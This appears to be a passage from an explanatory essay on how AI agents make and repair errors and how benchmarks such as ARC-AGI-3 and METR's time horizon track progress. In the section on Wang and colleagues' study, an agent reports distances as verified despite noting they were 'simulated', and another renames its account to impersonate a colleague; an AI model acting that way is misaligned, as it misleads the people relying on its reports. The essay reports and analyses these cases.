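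Errors per run depend on the number of steps as well as the error rate per step, because an agent that finishes in fewer steps has fewer chances to go wrong. Duan and colleagues also discarded runs whose labels were incomplete or inconsistent, including 56 of the 360 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 21 of the 360 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If runs with more errors were harder to label, the table understates how many errors Claude 3.7 Sonnet made.

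Kimi K2.5 made the fewest errors but repaired a smaller share of them than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The three agents also often recovered on different tasks. Among the tasks where at least one agent repaired all its errors, only one did so on 53%, and all three did so on 8%. Luck may explain part of this, but recovery doesn't look like a single skill that better models have more of.

Repairs were usually quick. The median repair came two steps after the error on OSWorld tasks and three steps after on a separate set of web tasks, where an agent using GPT-5 repaired 33% of its 201 errors. The web records had no screenshots, so the labellers may have missed some repairs. Agents typically noticed an error within about a step. When they visibly noticed an OSWorld error and then fixed it, the fix came within two more steps in 73% of cases, although the slowest repair took 78 steps. In 172 of the 725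 repairs, the agent gave no clear sign of noticing the error. For example, an agent might keep switching between two product pages and then just pick the right product.

In the 727 runs with errors, agents completed 60% of tasks when they repaired every error, 18% when they repaired some, and 21% when they repaired none. This fits the idea that one remaining error can make a task fail. But we can't tell from these figures how much the repairs contributed, because an easy task makes both repair and completion more likely. The 21% also shows that an unrepaired error isn't always fatal. The recovery formula counts every unrepaired error as fatal, so using these repair rates in it would give a success rate that is too low.

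After repairing one error, an agent repaired 76% of later errors of the same type in that run, but only 48% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first repair. If so, past errors can sometimes help an agent, although in the controlled tests a record full of errors led to more errors. But the types of error an agent has already repaired are probably easier to repair, which could produce the same pattern without any learning.

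### Tests in which agents rarely recover

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) found far less recovery. Ten open models first attempted three sets of tasks: customer service with a simulated user, scripted requests that require the right function calls, and errands in simulated personal apps. The researchers saved 129 situations immediately after an error, including the conversation so far and the state of every account or app. They then had 12 models continue from those situations. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol did best, fully recovering in 16% of its unaided attempts. Together, the 12 models corrected the error in about 2% of their unaided attempts.

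Full recovery is a much stricter standard than repair in ReInBench. The agent must correct the error, damage nothing else and finish the original task. In customer service it must also follow the company's rules and tell the user about the error. GPT-6.1-sol corrected 21% of the errors, so part of the difference comes from what happened after the correction. With a repair plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of the 38 customer-service errors, but it never did what the user had asked for.

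In the simulated apps, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test left the original error in place. Some of these left a duplicate payment. Someone who counted only completed tasks would record all 40 as successes.

The errors were also harder. A misplaced "SEA" is visible on the screen, but when an agent switches on roaming for the wrong phone line, the software reports success. In most cases, the model also had to deal with another model's error rather than its own. Dokme and colleagues proved that 15 of the 129 errors were impossible to fix and found no fix for another 57, of which the models corrected only four. GPT-6.1-sol faced 37 errors with a known fix. Given three attempts at each, it corrected the error in 37% of attempts and fully recovered in 26%.

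In nine of 30 function-calling runs that the researchers examined state by state, the agent's error was impossible to correct from the moment it happened. One agent was supposed to add a company's stock to a watchlist but ordered a share instead. The trading system could cancel the order but not erase it, and the researchers required its complete removal, though most customers would presumably accept a cancellation. In the three-state model, an error that nobody can undo moves a run directly from sound to failed, so better checking afterwards can't help.

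Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, measured the error and recovery rates of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on customer-service and function-calling tasks. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judged every step, classing 19.5% of steps as errors and 18.7% of those errors as later repaired. That leaves an unrepaired error on 15.8% of steps, which would give a horizon length of about four steps.

Many of these errors can't have made the run fail, however. In customer service, 96% of runs contained an error, and the model repaired every error in only 3% of those. That leaves only about 7% of runs with no unrepaired error, yet the model completed about 34% of the tasks. Roughly a quarter of its runs must have succeeded despite an error that the judge considered unrepaired, so either those errors did no harm or the judge was too strict.

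The worst figures come from Wang and colleagues' study of 95 failed runs in which several agents worked together. In 68 of these runs, or 72%, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent whose job was to check the results noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or changing the plan, but they never fully removed the mistaken belief or plan that had caused the trouble.

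Wang and colleagues also describe a run from another collection in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.

But the study sampled only failed runs, which all but guarantees a low recovery rate. It left out runs in which agents made an error, repaired it and finished the task. Within each failed run, it recorded the earliest error whose effects reached the final failure, which excluded any error the agents had fully repaired. The agents did repair some errors. In 11 of 88 runs, people had blamed the failure on an earlier step than the study did, and in most of these cases that step was a real error that the agents had later repaired.

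A language model, Claude, did the labelling, and nobody measured how far human labellers would agree with it. Still, the finding about ignored evidence doesn't depend on how often agents recover. The typical error occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run, so there was usually plenty of time to fix it. The agents often already had the information they needed to recover, and might have done so by using it better.

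### Whether better models repair more of their errors

These studies can't be compared directly with each other, but Dokme and colleagues tested three OpenAI models on the same errors. Every error in this comparison has a known fix, and each model had three attempts at each error. The customer-service errors all come from a simulated phone company. The table shows how often the models corrected the error, whether or not they completed the task.

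| Model | Phone company, unaided | Phone company, with repair plan | Function calls, unaided | Function calls, with repair plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 28% | 0% | 35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 54% | 11% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 50% | 91% | 25% | 74% |

GPT-5.4-mini is a small model and ran with reasoning switched off, so it is fairer to compare the other two. Unaided correction rose from 11% to 25% on function calls and from 0% to 50% at the phone company, where the rise looks like a new ability. GPT-5.5 completed two thirds of the phone-company tasks without correcting any errors. Telling it that it had made a mistake didn't help, and when told which action was the mistake, it made one correction in 54 attempts. But with a plan it corrected more than half, so it could carry out the repairs. Its difficulty was closer to working out that a repair was needed and what the repair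 should be.

The jump is real but narrow. Of the 18 phone-company errors, 17 involved acting on the wrong thing, such as the wrong phone line, and they came from only 14 tasks. A model that had learned to check for that one kind of mistake could improve this much without getting better at recovering from other kinds.

A more accurate model can also correct a smaller share of its errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measured how often three models corrected their own wrong answers without outside help. The most accurate, a DeepSeek model that got 94% of answers right, corrected 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% and a Claude model 29.1%. The paper calls this the accuracy-correction paradox. According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), the paper's explanation is that a stronger model's errors are deeper and harder to correct.

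An invented example shows how this can happen even if the stronger model is better at repairing every kind of error:

| | Careless slips | Deep errors | All errors repaired | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 80, repairs 40% | 20, repairs 10% | 34 of 100 (34%) | 66 |
| Stronger model | 10, repairs 50% | 20, repairs 15% | 8 of 30 (27%) | 22 |

The stronger model no longer makes most of the careless slips, which were easy to repair, so its recovery rate drops from 34% to 27% even though it leaves only a third as many errors uncorrected. Something similar may be true of the DeepSeek model, which was still wrong on 5% of questions after its corrections. A model that corrected 29.1% of its errors would have to start out wrong on only about 7% of questions to do as well.

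The evidence for the paradox is thin, since it comes from three models, one of them very old, and the most accurate made few errors to correct. Recovery was also unusually hard in that setting, because a model that rereads its own answer gets no new information, while an agent can see what its action did. In their survey of research on long tasks, Chen and colleagues report that self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning without such outside evidence. ReInBench, where agents had outside evidence, shows no consistent paradox. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made fewer errors than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and repaired a larger share of them. Kimi K2.5 made fewer still, but repaired a slightly smaller share than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

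Noticing an error and correcting it also seem to be separate skills. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors and corrected about a quarter of them. The Claude model detected 10.1% but corrected more. A model can correct an error it hasn't identified by working through the problem again and getting it right. When the models were given their own guesses about where the error was, they corrected fewer errors.

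When Li and Cai trained Qwen3-8B with ordinary reinforcement learning, it made fewer errors but repaired about the same share of them. They then tried two methods of teaching recovery directly. In one, a stronger model compares a poor attempt at a task with a better one and writes a hint about where the poor attempt went wrong. Qwen3-8B resumes the poor attempt with the hint and learns to behave the same way without one. This method raised the share of errors repaired by only 2.5 percentage points over ordinary training, and the model still left about four in five unrepaired. Its score on the two tests was 39.6 before training, 41.3 after ordinary training and 45.4 after the new method. Fewer errors probably account for more of the gain than better recovery does.

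Larger models don't reliably recover better either. With a repair plan, Gemma-4-31B fully recovered more often than Llama-3.3-70B or the much larger Qwen3-235B. Some newer models clearly repair more errors than their predecessors, but the improvement depends on the kind of error and on how developers trained the model. There is stronger evidence that better models leave fewer errors unrepaired than that they recover better in general, and unrepaired errors are what matter in a long task.

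### The model or the software around it

An agent consists of a model and the software that runs it, which supplies its tools, keeps its records and controls what happens when something fails. When an agent recovers from an error, either could be responsible. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the software's effect by changing it while keeping the model the same. The test used 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden checklist. After each submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had failed to meet.

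An agent usually has to carry on from wherever its mistakes have left it. AgentRewind saves the agent's files and its record of the conversation at each step. If the agent decides it is stuck, it can choose an earlier step, restore both, and continue with a note about what it has learned. With both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, this method completed more tasks than carrying on as usual, starting again with notes, or having another model check each action for safety. Agents that carried on as usual were the first to stop making progress.

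The note probably matters because an agent that knows its plan failed has a reason to try another. Wang and colleagues judged that returning to an earlier point would have repeated the fault in most of their failed runs, but they had in mind an agent that goes back with the same bad plan. AgentRewind restores only files, however, so it can't take back a message or a payment, and in these tests the checklist told the agent that something was wrong.

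Success also depends heavily on the choice of model. When Zhuang and colleagues ran seven models in the same basic software, success rates ranged from 28% for Kimi K2.5 to 73% for Qwen3.7-Max. GPT-5.4 completed 62% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 mini 34%. Yet Kimi K2.5 made the fewest errors per run of the three models compared on OSWorld tasks, so performance on one kind of work may be a poor guide to a model's general reliability.

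Software can also cause failures that look like the model's. In one collection of 58 failed runs, Wang and colleagues found that a content filter had cut off the coordinating agent in 26. In 25 of these, the software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labelled the collection blamed another agent for 21 of those 25 failures.

The ReInBench figures don't separate the model's contribution from the software's. Duan and colleagues count a repair as the agent's own even if it relied on a retry or reflection procedure that developers had built into the software, so some of the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could come from the software. In *SecondChance*, by contrast, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol had the same errors to correct, the same tools and the same low reasoning setting, so the extra corrections most likely came from the model itself.

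## General progress and sudden gains in frontier models

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that come without instructions. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best score by a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day) was about 0.5%. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. Measures that combine many tests also rose over those months, but much less steeply. A single test and a combined measure can differ this much even if they reflect the same underlying progress.

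### One scale for many tests

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale for comparing models over time. A plain average would be misleading, because some tests are much harder than others and developers don't run every model on every test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains one solution in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), where it builds a similar index from mathematics questions. Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a steepness a. The chance that the model answers correctly is:

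1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best fit the actual results. Two questions of equal difficulty (b = 3) show how much the steepness matters:

| Model's ability | Correct if steepness is 1 | Correct if steepness is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 27% | 2% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 73% | 98% |
| 5 | 88% | almost 100% |

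Ability rises by the same amount from each row to the next. The models improve gradually on the first question, but on the second they go from almost certain failure to almost certain success in two steps. So the index can rise steadily even if models master individual tasks suddenly, just as many small jumps can add up to a smooth loss curve. Long tasks are likely to have steep curves, because small errors accumulate over many steps.

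The index can't show that ability is a single quantity, because its formula assumes that it is. The size of a point is also arbitrary. On Epoch AI's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150, but nobody knows whether the next 20 points will represent the same amount of intelligence. The estimates are uncertain too, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduces a better way to measure that uncertainty.

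### The jump that came with reasoning models

Since the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, the index has risen along a roughly straight line that doesn't continue the earlier one. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the scores available at a given date, checked how well each predicted the next six months of scores, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. It did this for the Capabilities Index, the mathematics index, METR's time horizon and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

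On the first three, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models' line starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. A single straight line since 2023 did worse on all three.

This is the best evidence so far for a sudden improvement across many tests, and it counts against the idea that progress is always smooth. A defender of the threshold view could fairly point to it and to o3's sudden gain on ARC-AGI-1. But the improvement across tests coincided with a change in how developers trained and ran models, and it didn't require models to reach a particular size. Epoch AI notes that three changes arrived within a few months of one another: developers used more reinforcement learning, models wrote out their reasoning, and models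 used more computation for each answer. Epoch AI can't separate the effects of these changes.

The improvement was also less general than the word "intelligence" suggests. The three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily reward correct ones. WeirdML showed no acceleration, possibly because it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration would be hard to detect.

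Later evidence suggests another acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called that figure very uncertain.

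In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi observes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an otherwise steady pace. The scores of unreleased models don't match that pattern, and he interprets the full set as an acceleration. Early graphs of emergent abilities had similar gaps because nobody had trained models of intermediate sizes. The public can't check the new data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it.

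### ARC-AGI-3

A player of ARC-AGI-3 must explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and then plan a way to win. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called the result a "meaningful step change".

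ARC Prize ran the model in two harnesses, which are programs that connect a model to the games. The standard harness lets any model save notes and carry them forward. The other, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. The table shows the scores at four levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
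|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Scores rose with each increase in reasoning under the standard harness, but were close to the maximum at every setting shown with the adapter. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the headline figure of 99.9% to the software. The software does explain the gap between the two sets of scores, since the model was the same. But the adapter would have had little reasoning worth preserving without a capable model.

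OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. With these settings, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. Without them, it had to relearn what it had forgotten about a game, so its low score was partly a measure of its memory.

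The standard harness gives the fairer comparison between developers, and even there scores rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months. If small, accumulating errors were the only obstacle, the compounding formula implies that the error rate per step would have had to fall about elevenfold, however many steps a game takes. This is only a rough estimate, because the score also depends on how efficiently the player acts. Still, the drop is too large to attribute to ordinary progress without further evidence.

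A missing ability is therefore a plausible explanation. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking and planning. Krakauer and colleagues might welcome such compact rules, but they would still ask whether the model can reuse them on other kinds of problem, and whether the rules are in its network or only in its written notes. Live Science reports that ARC Prize doesn't treat a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence either, because the games are closed worlds that always respond the same way to the same action.

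Newer results leave less room for improvement. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter in December. In a separate competition on ARC-AGI-3, the team Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, using an open system that runs offline. Whatever the games require, a team can now do fairly well at them without access to a leading company's model.

### METR's time horizon

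METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, tracks progress on long tasks, mostly in software. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by timing people, then has models attempt it. It fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A model with a 12-hour horizon may spend much less than 12 hours on a task that takes a person that long.

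*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, or doubled every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. If error rates fell in proportion, they would drop about threefold in six months, well short of the elevenfold drop that ARC-AGI-3 seems to require.

The growth is steady only in the sense that the horizon keeps multiplying by a similar amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tenfold increases in task length don't all make tasks harder by the same amount, so this growth doesn't imply steady progress in ability. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he estimated that difficulty for the systems hardly increases between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is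 therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model that improved at a constant pace would appear to improve quickly through the first range and then slow down.

METR is running out of tasks at the top of the range. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31 in January, but the *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. When a model solves almost every task, the data can't show how much further it could go. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), by a METR employee, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The human times for many of the longest tasks are also estimates rather than measurements.

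In November 2026, METR released a new version of its time horizon measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

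### How success falls as tasks get longer

A 50% time horizon is one point on the curve relating a model's success rate to task length. The rest of the curve matters to anyone who needs a higher success rate, and its shape may help explain why models fail.

Hamilton (2026) compares three ways to draw it. METR uses an S-shaped curve called a logistic. The philosopher Toby Ord instead proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. This is the compounding formula with minutes as the steps. Hamilton allowed the failure rate to change with length, so that the chance of success on a task of length t is:

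exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

The number λ determines the length of the tasks a model can manage. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If κ is below 1, the rate falls over time, so an agent that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second than it was in the first. Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models.

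Suppose three models each have a 50% horizon of 10 hours but follow different curves. In the table, the logistic curve's 80% horizon is assumed to be a quarter of its 50% horizon.

| | Constant failure rate | Falling rate (κ = 0.6) | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 20-hour task | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| Longest task at 80% success | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
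| Longest task at 99% success | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Longest task at 99.9% success | 52 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 36 seconds |

A failure rate that falls during a task improves the chance of finishing very long tasks, but it must be high at the start, so even short tasks sometimes go wrong. At 99.9% success, the three models' estimates differ by a factor of more than 70, though all three have the same time horizon. We can't tell from METR's data which curve is right, because Hamilton's curve fitted seven of the 14 language models better and the logistic curve fitted the other seven better.

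Hamilton also found that λ improved greatly in more capable models but κ didn't clearly vary with capability. He suggests that scaling makes errors rarer but doesn't make models get better at recovering as a task goes on, whereas people do. That would fit the earlier evidence that recovery depends on the kind of error and the training. But he warns that the two numbers are hard to estimate separately, especially for weak models that fail almost every task.

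A mix of easy and hard tasks is a simpler explanation for a falling failure rate. If a model has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task without failing and a 30% chance for a hard one, and half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, it will succeed on 60% of one-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would then predict 36% for two-hour tasks, but the model will succeed on 45%, because the two-hour tasks it completes are mostly easy ones. The failure rate seems to fall even though the hourly chance of failure on each task stays the same. The controlled tests, which kept the difficulty of each step the same, found that errors became more common in long runs.

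OpenAI's figures on real work show the same pattern. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it estimates how often its agents completed research tasks on their own:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If the failure rate were constant and the second group of tasks took twice as long, the agents should have succeeded at about 5% of them in March and 21% in October. They did much better both times, which is consistent with a κ of about 0.45. Mixed difficulty could well be the reason, because the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

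The change over time is easier to explain. By the same arithmetic as for the invoices, if agents became half as likely to fail at any point, 23% would rise to 48% and 13% to 36%. The actual figures for October were 46% and 35%, so both groups improved almost exactly as that change would predict, with no new ability. Better tools or a different mix of tasks could have produced the same numbers, though, and an average gain can hide new abilities in particular kinds of work.

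The curve might also reflect gaps in what models can do. A task that takes a person longer usually requires more separate skills and pieces of knowledge, so it is more likely to include something the model can't do. Success would then fall with length even if the model never made random slips, and a few hard subtasks would decide the outcome. Models would improve as they became able to do more of these subtasks.

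Repeated attempts can help to tell these explanations apart, as with the handwritten invoice. METR's set has 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours. Planned Obsolescence reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least sometimes, including four reliably. It never solved the other five, which may have needed something it lacked. On the remaining ten, the result varied from one attempt to the next, so chance played a part and hard subtasks can't fully explain the failures.

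### An exercise with 32 steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models on a cybersecurity exercise in which an agent works through 32 steps on a simulated network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole exercise in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version finished it in 6 of 10. Someone who counted only completed exercises would conclude that the ability to do this first appeared with Mythos Preview.

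The last two columns are calculated from these results, assuming that all the steps were equally hard and each run ended at its first failure. The institute didn't measure them.

| Model | Result | Implied success per step | Implied chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 steps on average | 95.3% | 22% |
| Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 finished | 96.3% | 30% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 finished | 98.4% | 60% |

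On this calculation, the models differ by only about three percentage points per step. But according to the first row, about a fifth of Opus 4.6's runs should have finished, and the institute didn't report that any did. Bad luck could explain this. With a 22% chance of finishing, all five of five attempts would fail about 30% of the time, and all ten of ten about 9% of the time.

Unequal steps could also explain the results. Suppose 31 of the steps are easy, each with a 99% chance of success, and the eighteenth is hard. A model that can never do the hard step will complete 15.6 steps on average and never finish, which is close to what Opus 4.6 did. A model that passes it 41% of the time will finish 30% of its runs, and one that passes it 82% of the time will finish 60%. The differences between the three results would then come from a single step. The averages and completion counts fit this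 explanation slightly better than they fit equal steps, but a record of where each run stopped would be much better evidence than either calculation.

Ten attempts are also too few for precise conclusions. The 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 attempts, and 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same 45% chance of finishing, their results would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. An agent can also often retry a failed step, so the implied success rate per step reflects both how often a model makes mistakes and how well it recovers from them.

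### Coding agents in late 2025

Some people who work with agents describe a sudden change around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Ben Hylak writes that the model "passed some critical threshold of one-shot accuracy". However, he explains this by gradual improvement. He suggests that the chance of a mistake fell from perhaps one in three to one in five, which mattered because errors compound, and that models also began to detect and correct their own mistakes.

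Hylak's numbers are illustrations, but they imply that repairing errors matters more than making fewer of them. Over ten steps without any repairs, an error rate of one in three gives a 2% chance of success, and one in five gives 11%, so the newer model would still fail about nine jobs in ten. If it also repaired four fifths of its errors, its chance would be 66%. So if agents really went from nearly useless to mostly successful, either better recovery must have accounted for much of the gain, or accuracy must have improved more than Hylak supposes. Duan and colleagues' comparison of two earlier Claude models found both fewer errors and more repairs.

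In *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, Kirgis (2026) also describes an "inflection point". He thinks it was reasonable in the summer of 2025 to believe that progress had stalled, but no longer reasonable by March 2026. He says that scores on tests of computer use had roughly doubled in six months, and that agents which used to get stuck on trivial problems could keep working for hours. In one experiment, agents had ten hours to train small language models, and the best agent raised the models' average score from 7.5% to about 23%.

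But Kirgis thinks models' usefulness to people has accelerated more than their scores on some benchmarks. This would happen if a gradual gain in reliability made agents useful for many jobs at around the same time. He also found that models had become much more accurate over the years but only slightly more consistent when they repeated a task. Claude Opus 4.6 was able to set up a game of tic-tac-toe through a whiteboard program but then lost the game.

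METR's measurements from those months don't show a clear break. Planned Obsolescence puts the time horizon of Opus 4.5 at about five hours, and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. In January its author predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by February thought that was far too low. This growth is fast, but the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 begins at 5.3 hours, barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5. The reports also come from people using agents whose surrounding software constantly changes, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the models.

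### Marcus's objections

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that some readers were wrong to take METR's estimate of about 16 hours for Mythos as a sign of imminent superintelligence. A quantity that keeps doubling needn't do so forever, he says, just as a baby that doubles its weight in four months won't keep doubling it until college. He also notes that Mythos was not far above the existing trend on Epoch AI's broader index.

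He objects that the graph covers only software tasks, and that much of the progress probably comes from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checkers rather than from larger models. Epoch AI's findings on programming and mathematics and METR's later results on judgement support his first objection. The writer Ramez Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents inside OpenAI and Google manage much shorter tasks in real work than extrapolations of METR's graph predict, and that the gap has been growing.

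ARC-AGI-3 is harder to fit into Marcus's account. Its games suit reinforcement learning because a computer can score them automatically, but they aren't programming or mathematics, and GPT-6 Astra had to discover the rules for itself. The adapter that raised the score to 99.9% supplied memory, and ARC Prize credits the model itself with turning the games into logical rules. If symbolic reasoning explains the success, as Marcus might say, a language model did at least some of that reasoning.

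Marcus mainly objects that 50% success is a low bar and that reliability is the central weakness of these systems. Kirgis agrees and prefers METR's graph for 80% success, since a model with a 50% chance of completing each of three tasks in a row will complete all three only one time in eight. The objection is stronger against claims about what models can do today than against the trend. If errors become half as common throughout a task, the 50%, 80% and 99% horizons all double, and Marcus says that the 80% graph has the same general shape as the 50% one.

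Nobody knows whether the same holds at 99%, where the three curves in Hamilton's comparison differ most. A tester would need more than a thousand tasks of similar length, marked almost without error, to distinguish a 99% success rate from a 98% one. Fithian's analysis of METR's data used 228 tasks of all lengths.
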